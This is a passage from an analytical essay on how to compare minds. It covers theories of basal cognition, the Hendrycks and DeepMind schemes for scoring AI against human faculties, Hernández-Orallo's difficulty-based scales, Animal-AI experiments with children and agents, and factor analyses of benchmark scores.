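| Agency | It anticipates possible futures and adjusts its dealings with its environment |
| Open-endedness | It can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as success |

The scheme allows that some forms of organisation can't be ranked against each other, so it doesn't arrange systems on a ladder. It describes organisms in more detail, and could distinguish a cell that repairs itself from one that also prepares for what is coming. But it is still biased towards organisms, because all four conditions come from a theory of living organisation. A program that anticipates events very well but has no part in its own survival would still score poorly.

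Machines are not entirely excluded from the agency axis. Solé and colleagues describe the homeostat, a machine built by the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. Whenever it left its safe range, it changed its internal settings at random until it became stable again. A robot that had to find its own power and replace its own worn parts would move further along the axis, while an office assistant program could become much more capable without moving along it.

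### Whether everything becomes a mind

Solé and colleagues define cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information. *The cognitive cell* adapts a similar definition from the comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth to cover microbes as well as animals. Critics say a definition this broad makes cognition trivial, because it could include anything that responds to its surroundings. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, 2025) describes several versions of this objection.

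The philosopher Fred Adams argues that cognition requires mental states with a particular kind of content. In *Are plants cognitive?*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo take him to mean that plants and bacteria respond only to the here and now, in a hardwired and inflexible way. They reply that plant behaviour resembles animal behaviour in many ways, and cite evidence that plants anticipate events and learn. This evidence challenges the claim that plants are inflexible, but someone who thinks cognition requires a particular kind of mental content could accept all of it and still deny that plants have such content.

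Loy and colleagues object that "learning" and "memory" in organisms without neurons may have little in common with what psychologists study under those names. One of Levin's own examples makes this worry reasonable. Slime moulds can learn to cross a salty bridge to reach food, and he describes the memory as the salt itself, which they absorb and store in their bodies. People don't learn to cross a bridge this way, but a memory axis would score both slime moulds and people without showing the difference.

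Scientists can use the same mathematical model of feedback control for a bacterium and an animal, but Carrie Figdor objects that the model leaves out how their behaviours are related in evolution and in meaning. Solé and colleagues' agency formula is similarly general, since it applies to anything with a state, a policy and a way of ceasing to exist.

Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims think these objections don't justify rejecting the whole approach. They compare it with research on how embryonic development evolved. Biologists have never agreed on a definition of "development", and the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr once called looking for shared genes in distant relatives "quite futile". In the 1980s, researchers found that fruit flies and many other animals share *Hox* genes, which help lay out the body from head to tail. But this raised the question of why animals with the same genes look so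 different. If bacteria and humans turn out to share some mechanisms of memory, researchers will still have to explain why human memory can do so much more.

Levin's test is whether talk of goals helps scientists predict and control what cells do. He describes cancer as a shrinking of the cone, in which cells lose electrical contact with their neighbours and stop working to maintain the body. This led him to predict that changing the electrical signals between cells could cause or prevent cancer. In experiments on genetically normal tadpoles, changing the voltage of certain cells made ordinary pigment cells behave like a spreading melanoma. The opposite change in voltage stopped human cancer genes from producing tumours. These results support his prediction, and the idea of the cone may have helped him make it, but a biologist could make the same prediction without saying that cells have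 goals.

Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* also denies that a sharp line separates true cognition from merely apparent cognition. It compares such a line to the legal rule that people become adults at 18, which is useful but doesn't correspond to a sudden change in anyone. Even if he is right, systems can differ greatly in cognition, as a child of five and an adult of forty differ in maturity.

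A taxonomy can include very simple systems without trivialising minds, because those systems can score very low on its axes. The objection that it trivialises minds is more serious when an axis fails to separate simple systems from complex ones. The agency formula has this problem, because it gives the self-destroying coin flipper a higher score than a bacterium looking for food.

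## Scoring AI against human faculties

In September 2026, soon after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man named a definition or a test that the model had met, and researchers have never agreed on one. Two recent schemes would make such claims easier to check. Their designers deliberately started from what humans can do, whereas Lyon's biogenic approach starts from what bacteria do.

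### Ten domains from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. It takes its dimensions of ability from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by using factor analysis to group correlated scores from over a century of mental tests.

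The theory has three levels, with the general factor *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction, at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement, from two versions of the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure minds rather than bodies, and they split long-term memory into storage and retrieval. They end up with ten domains, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

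| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Repeat a short list in a different order | 2 | 4 |
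| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way out of a maze; generate an image | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Do simple sums quickly; react to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

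GPT-5 scored zero for storage because it couldn't retain new information between sessions. It scored four points for retrieval, all for producing ideas fluently, and none for accuracy because it often made up facts.

These scores are now old. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' official page still listed only these two totals, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 figures in November. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, has forecast a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He first made the forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) and says newer models have made him more confident in it.

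Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model under this scheme, but two graders may reach different totals. A score of 100 points represents an imagined person who has mastered every domain, and few real people would reach it. Someone born blind would lose most of the 14 points for visual processing and visual working memory, yet still have general intelligence. Three points are for generating images and short videos, although no adult can produce a video without equipment.

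### Adding up the domains

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to reward breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that an AI scoring 90% on speed and zero on long-term storage would still get nine points for its speed. He doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions can be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about a system that scores 90% overall but has a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of domain scores.

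They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. But their total is an arithmetic mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes, so a strength in one domain makes up for a weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would lower the total sharply if any score were low. It would hardly be more informative, though, because it would give GPT-5 a total of zero, the same as a system with no abilities at all.

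The total also depends on how the domains are divided. The list of 16 broad abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If we merge them again, GPT-5 scores 2 out of 10 for the combined domain, and its average over nine domains is 61% instead of 57%. GPT-4's average rises only from 27% to 28%.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory, which lists abilities but doesn't set their weights. The paper gives half the total weight to sensing and movement and half to the average of four cognitive domains. A model with full marks in those four domains but no ability to sense or move would score 50%, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues wouldn't penalise it for being unable to move.

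*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out an advantage of using a fixed list. A system can't pass by excelling only in the domains that suit it, because psychologists settled the structure before anyone saw the system's results.

However, the theory is based on studies of how people differ from one another, and factor analysis can't find a dimension on which everyone scores the same. If every adult in a study can remember having met the tester yesterday, that ability won't show up as a factor, even though AI systems may differ greatly in it. Hendrycks and colleagues do test this ability, but they can't use the statistics behind the theory to decide how much it should count.

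### Ten faculties and a human sample

Google DeepMind published its scheme, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, in March 2026. It argues that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It names ten faculties, the last two of which combine several of the others:

- perception, or taking in information from the environment;
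- generation, or producing text, speech, movements and computer actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking;
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses;
- problem solving;
- social cognition, or understanding social situations and responding appropriately.

Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though DeepMind would measure it separately. The protocol has three stages.

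1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and developers shouldn't see them in advance. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, examples, response format and tools.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms, and put the ten results together as a profile.

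The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school (high school in the US). DeepMind wants a wide range of people, but it also wants to predict performance in situations that require adult knowledge and formal education. A percentile therefore compares a system only with adults who have at least this much schooling.

The profiles in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* are of imaginary systems. Several faculties had few good tests, so when the company announced the paper, it offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

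DeepMind accepts that its list may include faculties that don't matter for AI and miss abilities that AI has and humans lack. Its examples of abilities humans lack include lidar, which measures distances with reflected laser light, and generating images directly. Another is receiving text directly as units of text, as language models do, rather than through the eyes or fingertips. DeepMind suggests that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

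### Turning raw scores into percentiles

In this invented example, 200 people try to repeat lists of digits. The longest list they can repeat is five digits for 40 people, six for 60, seven for 50, eight for 30, nine for 14 and twelve for the other 6. A system's percentile is the share of people it beats, not counting ties. The last column shows its standard score, which is its distance from the human average (6.74 digits) divided by the standard deviation (1.49), a measure of how much people vary.

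| System's longest list | People it beats | Percentile | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 digits | 40 | 20 | −0.5 |
| 7 digits | 100 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 10 digits | 194 | 97 | 2.2 |
| 13 digits | 200 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 1,000,000 digits | 200 | 100 | About 672,000 |

Repeating one more digit raises a system from the 20th percentile to the 50th, but going from 13 digits to a million leaves its percentile unchanged. The 100th percentile also doesn't mean that a system beats every human, because someone outside the sample can probably repeat more than twelve digits. DeepMind considers requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty, but notes that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

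The Hendrycks scheme has a similar ceiling. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics in 2025. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, but the scheme couldn't give it a higher mathematics score than GPT-5's. Scores could keep rising on a scale based on what each task demands instead of how people perform.

Standard scores have no ceiling either. *AGC-Bench* (2026) used them to compare people and language models on one scale across five creativity tasks, such as finding unusual uses for an object and writing a short story. The researchers tested 224 people and, after removing irrelevant answers, kept 201 people and 80 models. They then scored the answers for novelty and diversity. But a standard score of 672,000 is hard to interpret, and its unit is still the amount by which people differ. If adults were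 nearly identical in some ability, a tiny improvement in a machine would raise its score enormously.

Percentiles provide a common unit that many other schemes lack. Digits remembered can't be added to seconds of reaction time, but "better than 70% of people" can describe a result on either test. But percentiles don't work for abilities no human has. Everyone in the sample would score zero at sensing with lidar, so a system that could barely detect a wall and one that could map a whole street would both be at the 100th percentile. In practice, lidar would probably not affect a system's score, because the first version of the taxonomy has no detailed entry for it. DeepMind says that later versions will need ways to include such abilities.

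A profile that looks average can be rare. DeepMind says that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real-world contexts. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet that standard. They are surely correlated, so the actual share is higher, but most people are below the median on at least one.

### The case for a human standard

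One argument for using humans as the standard is that claims about AGI are claims about human tasks. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in 1997, meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can work wherever people would otherwise need human intelligence. We couldn't use a test of some other kind of generality to check whether Huang and Brockman were right. Hendrycks and colleagues add that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that psychologists have spent decades developing tests for them.

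People also need to know which systems can replace or assist them. Most jobs suit human faculties because humans have always done them, so a machine that lacks one of these faculties may fail at a job even if it is strong in all the others. Users could tell from GPT-5's zero for storage, for example, that someone else would have to keep track of what a client had said last week.

This practical argument supports comparing AI with people, but it gives less support to comparing them faculty by faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation. DeepMind says companies still have to test a system on the work itself, and researchers have yet to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. Calculators replaced a lot of human labour without any social cognition. For an employer, a trial on the job will usually be more useful than a profile, although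 the profile may help explain why a trial went badly.

Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the idea of AGI, as calling the human level "an arbitrary point". It is arbitrary, but it can still be a useful reference point, as sea level is for measuring mountains. Percentiles are more limited because they cannot measure how far a system exceeds the best performer in the sample.

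Both schemes at least make their standard explicit, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel do when they call a mind "strange". But people can still apply a human standard unfairly.

### Two errors that underrate language models

Millière and Rathkopf describe two errors of this kind. One, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is assuming that a model which fails a test must lack the ability being tested. Hu and Frank (2024) showed how this can happen with grammar. In one version of their experiment, they gave models two sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked which was better. In another, they asked nothing and compared the probabilities a model assigned to the two sentences. The models often did better when they didn't have to answer a question. A model, like many people, can therefore follow a rule of grammar while being bad at making judgements about it.

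It isn't always clear which of a test's demands are incidental. In 2023 Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new task required counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly unless they could run code. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet. Someone who thinks following an unfamiliar order is part of reasoning by analogy could reasonably side with Lewis and Mitchell.

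A defender of a model's ability can always blame its failure on some incidental demand of the task, just as a defender of Macphail's null hypothesis can always blame an animal's failure on hunger or eyesight. Millière and Rathkopf propose looking inside the model to find what caused the failure. Researchers can also change the suspected cause and test again. Some models fail a problem when they have to answer at once but solve it with more computing time, which shows that they did not fail at first for lack of ability.

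GPT-6 Astra is a recent example. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the harness.

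There is good reason to be wary of such software. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports that purpose-built harnesses helped models in environments the designers had seen, but the gains didn't carry over to new ones. Those harnesses contained strategies people had worked out. Letting a model keep its own reasoning seems different to me, because withholding it is like taking away someone's notes after every move. The higher score is probably the better guide to what the whole system can do. DeepMind also prefers to test whole systems, provided the people in the comparison have the same tools.

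The other error Millière and Rathkopf describe is mechanistic chauvinism, the dismissal of a working method because humans don't use it. One example comes from an experiment they cite for another purpose, in which Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition. This works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network at first memorised the answers it had seen, but later developed a general method based on trigonometry, which no person would use for such sums. If the network answers new sums correctly, it is hard to see why using trigonometry should count against it.

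The same network also shows how an ability can exist without appearing in test results. After the general method had formed, the memorised answers still interfered with it, so the network kept doing badly on new sums until further training removed those answers.

Hendrycks and colleagues come close to mechanistic chauvinism when they discuss memory. They use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that make up for poor long-term memory, such as rereading a very long record of earlier work or searching a database. They object partly because rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task builds up weeks of material, which is a fair criticism of any system with those problems. But they also say that looking things up can't replace an integrated memory, which assumes that memory has to work in a particular way. DeepMind regards the division into short-term and long-term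 memory as specific to human brains, and would assess only how well a system keeps track of information over time. If an AI could search a database to recall last month as well as a person can, DeepMind would give it credit, but Hendrycks and colleagues probably wouldn't.

Critics can also hold machines to a higher standard of accuracy than humans. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) links this to Buckner's anthropofabulation. Linguists often excuse human mistakes in grammar as slips that don't reflect underlying knowledge, but a critic might expect a network to be almost perfect before crediting it with the same knowledge. DeepMind's percentiles avoid this problem because the human scores include people's mistakes.

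### Reading human abilities into a good score

The opposite error is to assume that a machine that passes a human test must have the ability the test measures in humans. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, explains that a correct answer doesn't reveal the method behind it. One of his examples is the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed.

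Thirty-one dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Those corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other, but every domino covers one of each. A program would get the same mark for the right answer whether it noticed this, tried every possible arrangement, or had read the solution online.

Tests designed for people usually rely on indirect signs of intelligence. Vocabulary is a reasonable sign of a child's intelligence if children of similar background have had similar chances to learn words. Designers choose the text a language model trains on, so its vocabulary is a much weaker sign of how well it learns. Practice can also make scores less informative. Roitblat cites a College Board estimate that 20 hours of practice raises a student's score on the SAT, a US college admission test, by 115 points. A language model may have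 trained on far more practice material than any student could get through.

Roitblat goes too far in concluding that human intelligence tests have no validity for machines. Researchers can check whether a model's score on such a test predicts how well it will do other work, and for some tests it may. But they can't assume it does just because the test works for people. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* also questions the assumption that language models should take tests meant for humans.

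Gary Marcus, another of Hendrycks's co-authors, took a similar view of Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model impressive but denied that its success proved AGI, and said the key question was how robust its abilities were. To guard against memorised answers, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions, and DeepMind recommends keeping them secret. Neither precaution would detect a method that works only on small problems. Rewording the domino puzzle might catch the program that had read the solution, but catching the one that tries every arrangement would require a much larger board.

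## Scoring animals, children and machines by what a task demands

In his 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds*, José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, proposes describing the difficulty of tasks first and then placing each subject by the difficulty it can handle. He starts from what we can work out before any test is run. For example, a larger board makes the domino puzzle harder for a program that tries every arrangement. DeepMind's percentiles instead rank a system within a sample of people.

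### Difficulty before ability

In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo (2015) uses the term "universal psychometrics" for measuring the cognitive features of humans, other animals, computers, hybrids and groups of these. Ranking within such a mixed population makes little sense, because a raven's percentile would depend on how many ants and copies of a chatbot we decided to include.

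In *From Tasks to Tests*, a chapter of the book, Hernández-Orallo (2017) discusses a distinction that the psychologist Edward Thorndike drew in 1927 between a subject's "altitude" and its "area". Altitude is the difficulty at which the subject reaches a given success rate, and area is the total number of tasks it gets right. Suppose an animal tries ten tasks at each of five levels of increasing difficulty and solves 10, 9, 5, 1 and 0 of them. Its area is 25 out of 50, and its altitude for 50% success is level 3. If the tester adds fifty more tasks at level 5 and the animal fails them all, its overall success rate falls from 50% to 25%, but its altitude stays at level 3.

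Scoring by what a task demands only helps if we can determine the task's difficulty without counting who fails. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) makes difficulty depend on the complexity of a policy, or rule for acting, that does the task acceptably well. "Walk to the food you can see" is a simple policy. A policy for finding hidden food is more complex because it must include remembering where the food went and getting round obstacles.

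The definition doesn't mention any species, but a policy that is simple for one body can be complex for another. "Fly towards the echo" may be enough for a bat, whereas a human would need instructions for producing and interpreting the echoes. The complexity of a policy is also hard to calculate for most real tasks, so researchers have estimated difficulty in other ways.

### Animal experiments in a simulated arena

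Hernández-Orallo and Shanahan worked on the Animal-AI Environment, which gives AI agents simulated versions of experiments from comparative cognition. The agent is a sphere in a square arena 40 times as wide as itself. It gains points by touching green and yellow balls, loses points as time passes, and fails at once if it touches a red ball or a red patch of floor. Walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks can help or hinder it.

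A 2019 competition had 300 tasks in ten levels of roughly increasing difficulty, from fetching visible food to using tools. Entrants knew which objects could appear but not what the problems would be. According to *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), nematode worms can solve some of the easiest tests, while only animals such as crows and chimpanzees solve the most complex ones.

Level 8 tests object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. In one task, two rewards move behind barriers and the agent has to retrieve both. An agent that responds only to what it can see has no target once the rewards disappear.

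In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) turned 40 of the tasks into an online game. They compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 agents from the competition, most of them trained by reinforcement learning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the children averaged 0.61 and the agents 0.34. The two groups did about equally well on two levels, fetching visible food and choosing between rewards, but the children were significantly better on the other eight. No agent passed level 8 on average.

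The study also tested the 2019 paper's assumption that human performance was close to 100%. The children's average was below the average pass mark, although at least six children solved each task. Voudouris and colleagues had warned that holding AI to an untested human standard would be an example of what Buckner calls anthropofabulation.

The children had twice as long for each task, to allow for slower reactions. Their results also seemed to depend more on experience with video games than on age, so the test partly measured practice with the controls. The agents' scores on a simple navigation task changed when the walls, floor and ceiling were a different colour, which suggests that the agents relied on irrelevant cues.

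The order of the levels matched the children's scores much better than the agents'. The children's average scores fell from level 1 to level 10, with a rank correlation of −0.82 between level and score. For the agents the correlation was −0.38, which could be due to chance with only ten levels. This is a problem for any single scale of difficulty, because a task that is easy for one kind of mind may be hard for another.

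The two best agents, called ironbar and Trrrrr, show what a total can hide. Their average scores were 0.490 and 0.488, but their percentiles among the children varied greatly from level to level:

| Level | ironbar | Trrrrr |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching food | 97th | 46th |
| Choosing between rewards | 38th | 72nd |
| Ignoring changes of colour | 1st | 18th |
| Finding hidden objects | 25th | 0th |
| All 40 tasks | 22nd | 22nd |

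Even a score on one level can mislead, since a task that tests understanding of hidden objects also requires steering. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes artificial agents built to show this. "Achilles Heel" agents understand that hidden objects still exist but are poor at something else, whereas "Fraudster" agents lack this understanding but behave as if they had it. An Achilles Heel agent that can't steer round obstacles might score lower than a Fraudster. To tell them apart, a researcher has to record what each task demands and look for a pattern in the failures. If an agent fails whenever there are obstacles, whether or not anything is hidden, poor steering is the more likely cause.

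In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tasks to three language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models completed some tasks on the first two levels but did worse than the children overall, and never beat the competition's top ten agents. Showing them an example of a solved task made no notable difference.

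The models controlled the sphere with written commands such as "turn 90 degrees", and saw only one picture after each set of commands. A model that turned right round could therefore fail to see a ball halfway through the turn. The models often just missed a ball they were trying to reach, and they had only 30 sets of commands per task. Their low scores may reflect these controls as well as a poor understanding of objects. Current models are also much more capable than those of 2024.

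### Eighteen scales for one question

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, rate each demand separately when a task mixes several. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

Zhou and colleagues use 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Unusualness and length can make a question harder without requiring more ability, as when ten easy sums are combined into one question that earns a mark only if all ten answers are right.

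The method has four steps.

1. **Rate each question.** A written guide describes levels from 0 to "5 or above" on each scale, with three examples per level. GPT-4o used these guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. One example is a puzzle in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Asking where Sally will look might be level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.
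2. **Fit a success curve for each model.** For each scale, the researchers plot the share of questions the model gets right at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. At each level they use only questions on which no other demand is higher, so that a hard calculation, for example, doesn't make a chemistry question look harder as chemistry.
3. **Read off the model's ability.** This is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. The 18 abilities together make up the model's profile.
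4. **Predict success on new questions.** A separate program learns how the 18 ratings, plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, relate to one model's successes and failures. It then estimates that model's chance of answering a new question correctly.

Zhou and colleagues applied this method to 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and knowledge of natural science, about 3,800 questions remained after the second step. The model got 62% of them right, and its ability score was 4.3. If the test had included each level 5 question 500 times, the model's accuracy would have fallen below 40%, but its curve and ability score would have stayed the same.

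A model with an ability of 4.3 has an even chance of success at level 4.3 and can still fail at lower levels. Suppose the natural logarithm of its odds of success falls by one with each level, though the real curve may be steeper or flatter. Its chance of success is then 79% at level 3, 57% at level 4 and 33% at level 5.

A profile can also explain failures. In an example from the paper, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues predict that the system will fail because its second ability is too low, even though its abilities add up to 9 and the demands to 5.

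We can measure the accuracy of the predictions by pairing questions that a model got right with questions it got wrong, and counting how often the program gave the first of each pair a higher chance of success. Guessing would score 0.5. The table gives average scores over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones. It compares predictions from the demand ratings with those of a small language model trained on the text of the questions.

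| Source of the new questions | Demand ratings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks already used in training | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings are most useful for predicting performance on unfamiliar material, but those predictions were less reliable for models that reason at length before answering. On new benchmarks, the prediction score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. One reason is that the collection had few questions hard enough for the best models, which still got many right at level 5. The models in the study are all old now, so testing today's models would require many more questions at the top of the scales.

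### The people in the scales

Zhou and colleagues call their measurements "non-populational" because a model's ability score doesn't depend on which other models they test, as it would with factor analysis or percentiles. But people still play a part in setting the levels.

The knowledge levels correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. The researchers noticed that about one person in 10<sup>*l*−1</sup> could answer a question at level *l*, or one in 100 at level 3, and made this a rule of thumb for every scale. They also give a stricter definition, in which 95% of groups of 10<sup>*l*</sup> people contain someone who answers correctly. For level 3, that requires a success rate *p* with 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup> = 0.95, which is about one person in 334. Like percentiles, levels defined this way give different abilities a common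 unit.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, make the scales' dependence on people explicit. They say the original scales lack "global norming", and define a question's level as −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*), where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. The base *B* can differ between scales. If it is 10 for one scale and 5 for another, level 4 means one person in 10,000 would answer correctly on the first and one in 625 on the second, so a model with an ability of 4 on both is much further ahead of most people on the first. After recalibrating the scales, Romero and colleagues found that AI's knowledge was higher, relative to people, than its other abilities.

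Nobody has given these tests to a sample of the whole world's population, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to estimate how everyone would do from the results of school tests and other studies, allowing for age, schooling, health and language. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of one group within it, and the best versions made only small errors. That is encouraging, but pupils who all sat the same test vary much less than people worldwide.

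A logarithmic scale extends further than percentiles but still has a limit. If only one of about eight billion people could answer a question, its level in base 10 would be 9.9. A question that nobody could answer would have no finite level. The same might be true of finding a moth in the dark by echolocation, although bats can do it. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a second guide for levels 5 to 10 and above, but the levels are defined by how many people succeed, and almost nobody would succeed at the top of that range.

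To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions, three to each question, and discussed any large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The researchers say that there are no true levels to compare with and that humans are not the gold standard, so they also rely on how well the ratings predict success. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its results were the easiest to predict, so its ratings may partly reflect what is hard for GPT-4o in particular. However, Llama 3.1 405B's results were almost as easy to predict.

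The choice of scales is less human-centred than in the schemes of Hendrycks and DeepMind, because it draws on comparative cognition and AI as well as human psychology, and leaves out working memory and processing speed as uninformative for machines. The *ADELE technical blog* suggests that a moderate number of basic capabilities may appear, to different degrees, in humans, animals and machines. But the questions are all text, and many come from exams, so a raven couldn't take the test. Animal-AI suits ravens better in principle, because they could perhaps learn to use a touchscreen version, but its tasks don't involve language.

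### Letting test scores choose the dimensions

Researchers could instead derive the dimensions from the data. They collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and apply factor analysis or the related method of principal components, much as earlier studies did when looking for a general factor in animals.

*One Capability or Many* (August 2026), the newest analysis, checked the validity of benchmarks in two ways, by the structure of their scores and by prediction. The two checks gave conflicting results on economic benchmarks for frontier AI. This can happen when a benchmark shares most of its variation with other tests but the rest reflects what an employer wants to know.

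Other recent studies found one dominant dimension. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed 19 models scored on the same five benchmarks. One component accounted for 90% of the variation and a second for 7%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave each model a single capability number, which predicted most of its scores well. But Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data also found a second component, "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Anthropic's Claude models.

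Earlier results were more mixed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews the first study of this kind, by Burnell and colleagues in 2023. They analysed 29 models and found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. A later analysis found a general factor accounting for 65.6% of the variation and a second factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

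These percentages depend heavily on which models are pooled. Suppose two tests measure unrelated skills, so that their scores are uncorrelated among models of the same generation. Three generations average 40, 60 and 80 on both tests, with a standard deviation of 5 within each generation. The variance is then about 267 between generations and 25 within them. If we pool all the models, the correlation between the tests is 267/(267 + 25), or 0.91, and one component accounts for about 96% of the variation, compared with only about half within any single generation.

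Real pools mix old and new models of different sizes, so some of the common factor probably reflects general progress in building models. Someone choosing between a 2023 model and a 2026 model can still safely expect the newer one to be better at most things, though the factor is less helpful for choosing between two of the latest models.

The choice of tests matters too, because leaving out a test that doesn't fit the pattern makes the pattern look stronger. If every pair of the five benchmarks were equally correlated, a first component of 90% would require a correlation of about 0.88 between them. But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also gives a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. MMLU-Pro wasn't among the five benchmarks. The low correlation may not be reliable, since the study treats as few as five models in common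 as enough for a robust result.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes the strong general factor it finds partly to a fault in the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. It proposes adding tests of more basic cognitive tasks. Someone has to choose those tests, so factor analysis still relies on human judgement, though in choosing the tests and models rather than in naming the dimensions.

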